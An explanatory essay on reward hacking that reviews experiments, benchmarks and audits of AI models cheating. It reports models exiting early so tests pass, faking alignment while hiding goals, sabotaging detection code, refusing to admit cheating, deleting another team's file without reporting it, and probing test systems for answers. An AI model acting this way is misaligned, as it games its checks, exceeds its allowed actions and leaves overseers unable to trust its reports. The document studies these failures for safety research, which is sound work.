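In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that cheats on coding tests becomes worse in ways beyond wasting compute and writing bad code. The experiment was deliberate, but it used real coding environments from the training of Anthropic's own models. The team chose environments that it knew were open to cheating and made sure the model knew how to cheat, either by training it further on documents that described the tricks or by describing them in the prompt.

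The model was rewarded for passing coding tests. As the team had expected, it learned to use tricks such as making the program exit with the code that signals success before any test could fail. At about the same point in training, it also began to do badly on behavioural tests unrelated to passing coding tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers simply asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear safe while hiding those goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

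This was an experiment, so the team was looking for misbehaviour from the start. A developer running ordinary tests might have missed it. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations similar to those prompts but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, as did safety training on more varied prompts. In the third remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, they told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

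The environments, tests and reward were the same, but the prompts differed in what they implied about the hack. The team's explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating against its developer's wishes also trains it, in effect, to be the kind of system that defies its developer, and that this carries over to other situations. By this account, a model that hacks when the prompt permits it is just following instructions. The explanation fits the result well, but the experiment does not show what happens inside the model.

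Inoculation prompting can limit the harm from hacks that nobody has found yet, but it does not repair the reward. A model trained this way still cheats on the tests, so the developer still has to fix the environments to get a good programmer. This experiment cannot show how often a model would run into such hacks without being taught about them, since the team supplied both the knowledge and the opportunity.

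In a news report, Faisal (2026) mentions August 2026 research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

### Paying a model to confess

Another approach is to let the model report its own cheating, but models do not reliably do this, even when asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

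An ordinary reward gives models little reason to admit to a shortcut. If a judge marks an answer down when the model admits to one, the model scores higher by staying silent, as happened in Google's run. OpenAI's researchers tried to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the answer in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and saying whether it followed them. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

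This lets the model benefit from cheating, but it would have benefited anyway if the verifier had missed the hack. The approach rests on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than inventing a cover story good enough to fool the judge, so training on honesty alone should favour the truth.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the model in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, including hallucination and reward hacking. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure combines how often the model misbehaves with how often it then fails to confess. It could mean that the model misbehaved in 20% of cases and hid 22% of that misbehaviour, or that it misbehaved in half of them and hid about 9%. The figure also doesn't measure how much the training helped. The measured effect of the training was smaller, and the team describes the improvement in honesty as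 modest.

Confessions help developers notice failures, but the reward for confessing does not directly discourage those failures. The method works best when the model can recognise what it did wrong. A model has nothing to confess if it misreads an instruction or honestly assesses its flattering advice as good, so confessions would probably have been of limited use against GPT-4o's sycophancy. The judge that scores honesty can also make mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit. Developers would also have to resist penalising an answer because of what the model confessed, since that would restore the incentive to hide failures.

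### Cheating rates across released models

All these accounts come from the developers or from people commenting on them, but the security start-up Gray Swan offers an outside measurement. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios are spread over 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

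| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences near the top mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and with 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be noise.

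These scores cannot show whether OpenAI has better rewards than Google or xAI. They describe finished models, whose tendency to cheat depends on much besides the reward formula. Two developers could use the same reward and get different results because one had removed more of the tasks with broken tests. A developer could also let a model learn to hack during RL and train the habit away afterwards. Capability matters too, since an agent that can do a task properly has less need to cheat.

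Comparing models from one company does not isolate the effect of reward design either. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon are almost 55 points apart, and Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are 10 points apart, but Google and Anthropic probably changed many parts of training between those versions. Neither has published a comparison that isolates the reward. To attribute the difference to reward design, someone would have to train the same starting model twice on the same tasks with different rewards and run Gray Swan's test on both resulting models. The laboratory experiments do something like this on small models.

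The test also picks up habits that did not come from RL. For example, an agent may delete another team's file because it never checked who was using it, and next-token training could produce that carelessness too. Gray Swan's scores are most useful to people choosing an agent, who need to know whether it cheats but can leave the developer to work out why. The company pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

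### Why nobody can say how often it happens

One well-documented case, such as GPT-4o, is enough to show that reward hacking can happen in a real product, not only in small models with contrived rewards. But we can't calculate a failure rate from such cases, because no developer publishes the number of training runs that went well. Developers also choose which failures to describe, and they can only describe the ones they noticed. Silent hacks are the hardest to notice, so they are probably the most under-reported.

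User complaints are a poor measure of how common reward hacking is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them into categories and put 217, or 6%, under reward hacking. The 6% is a share of complaints, not of use, and the site labels its entries as reports, not verified events. A popular model will collect more complaints than an obscure one even if it behaves better, and users don't report hacks that fool them.

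Audits of test runs do have a denominator, but the answer depends heavily on which one the auditor picks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, went through 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. Models looked up published solutions on the web or read the answer from files belonging to the test system. His figures can be set beside those from two earlier audits that he cites:

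| Audit | Runs counted | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards agency | All logs from the Cybench benchmark | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis, ordinary prompt | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis, ordinary prompt | All runs | about 15% |

The last two rows describe the same runs. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all attempts, or 37% of the passes, succeeded by cheating. The choice of denominator alone cannot account for the gap between his results and the earlier ones. Differences in the models, the tasks, web access and the definition of cheating may all have contributed.

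The prompt also affects how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models which behaviours were forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, his measure of their propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four of them cheated more under the stricter prompts than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.
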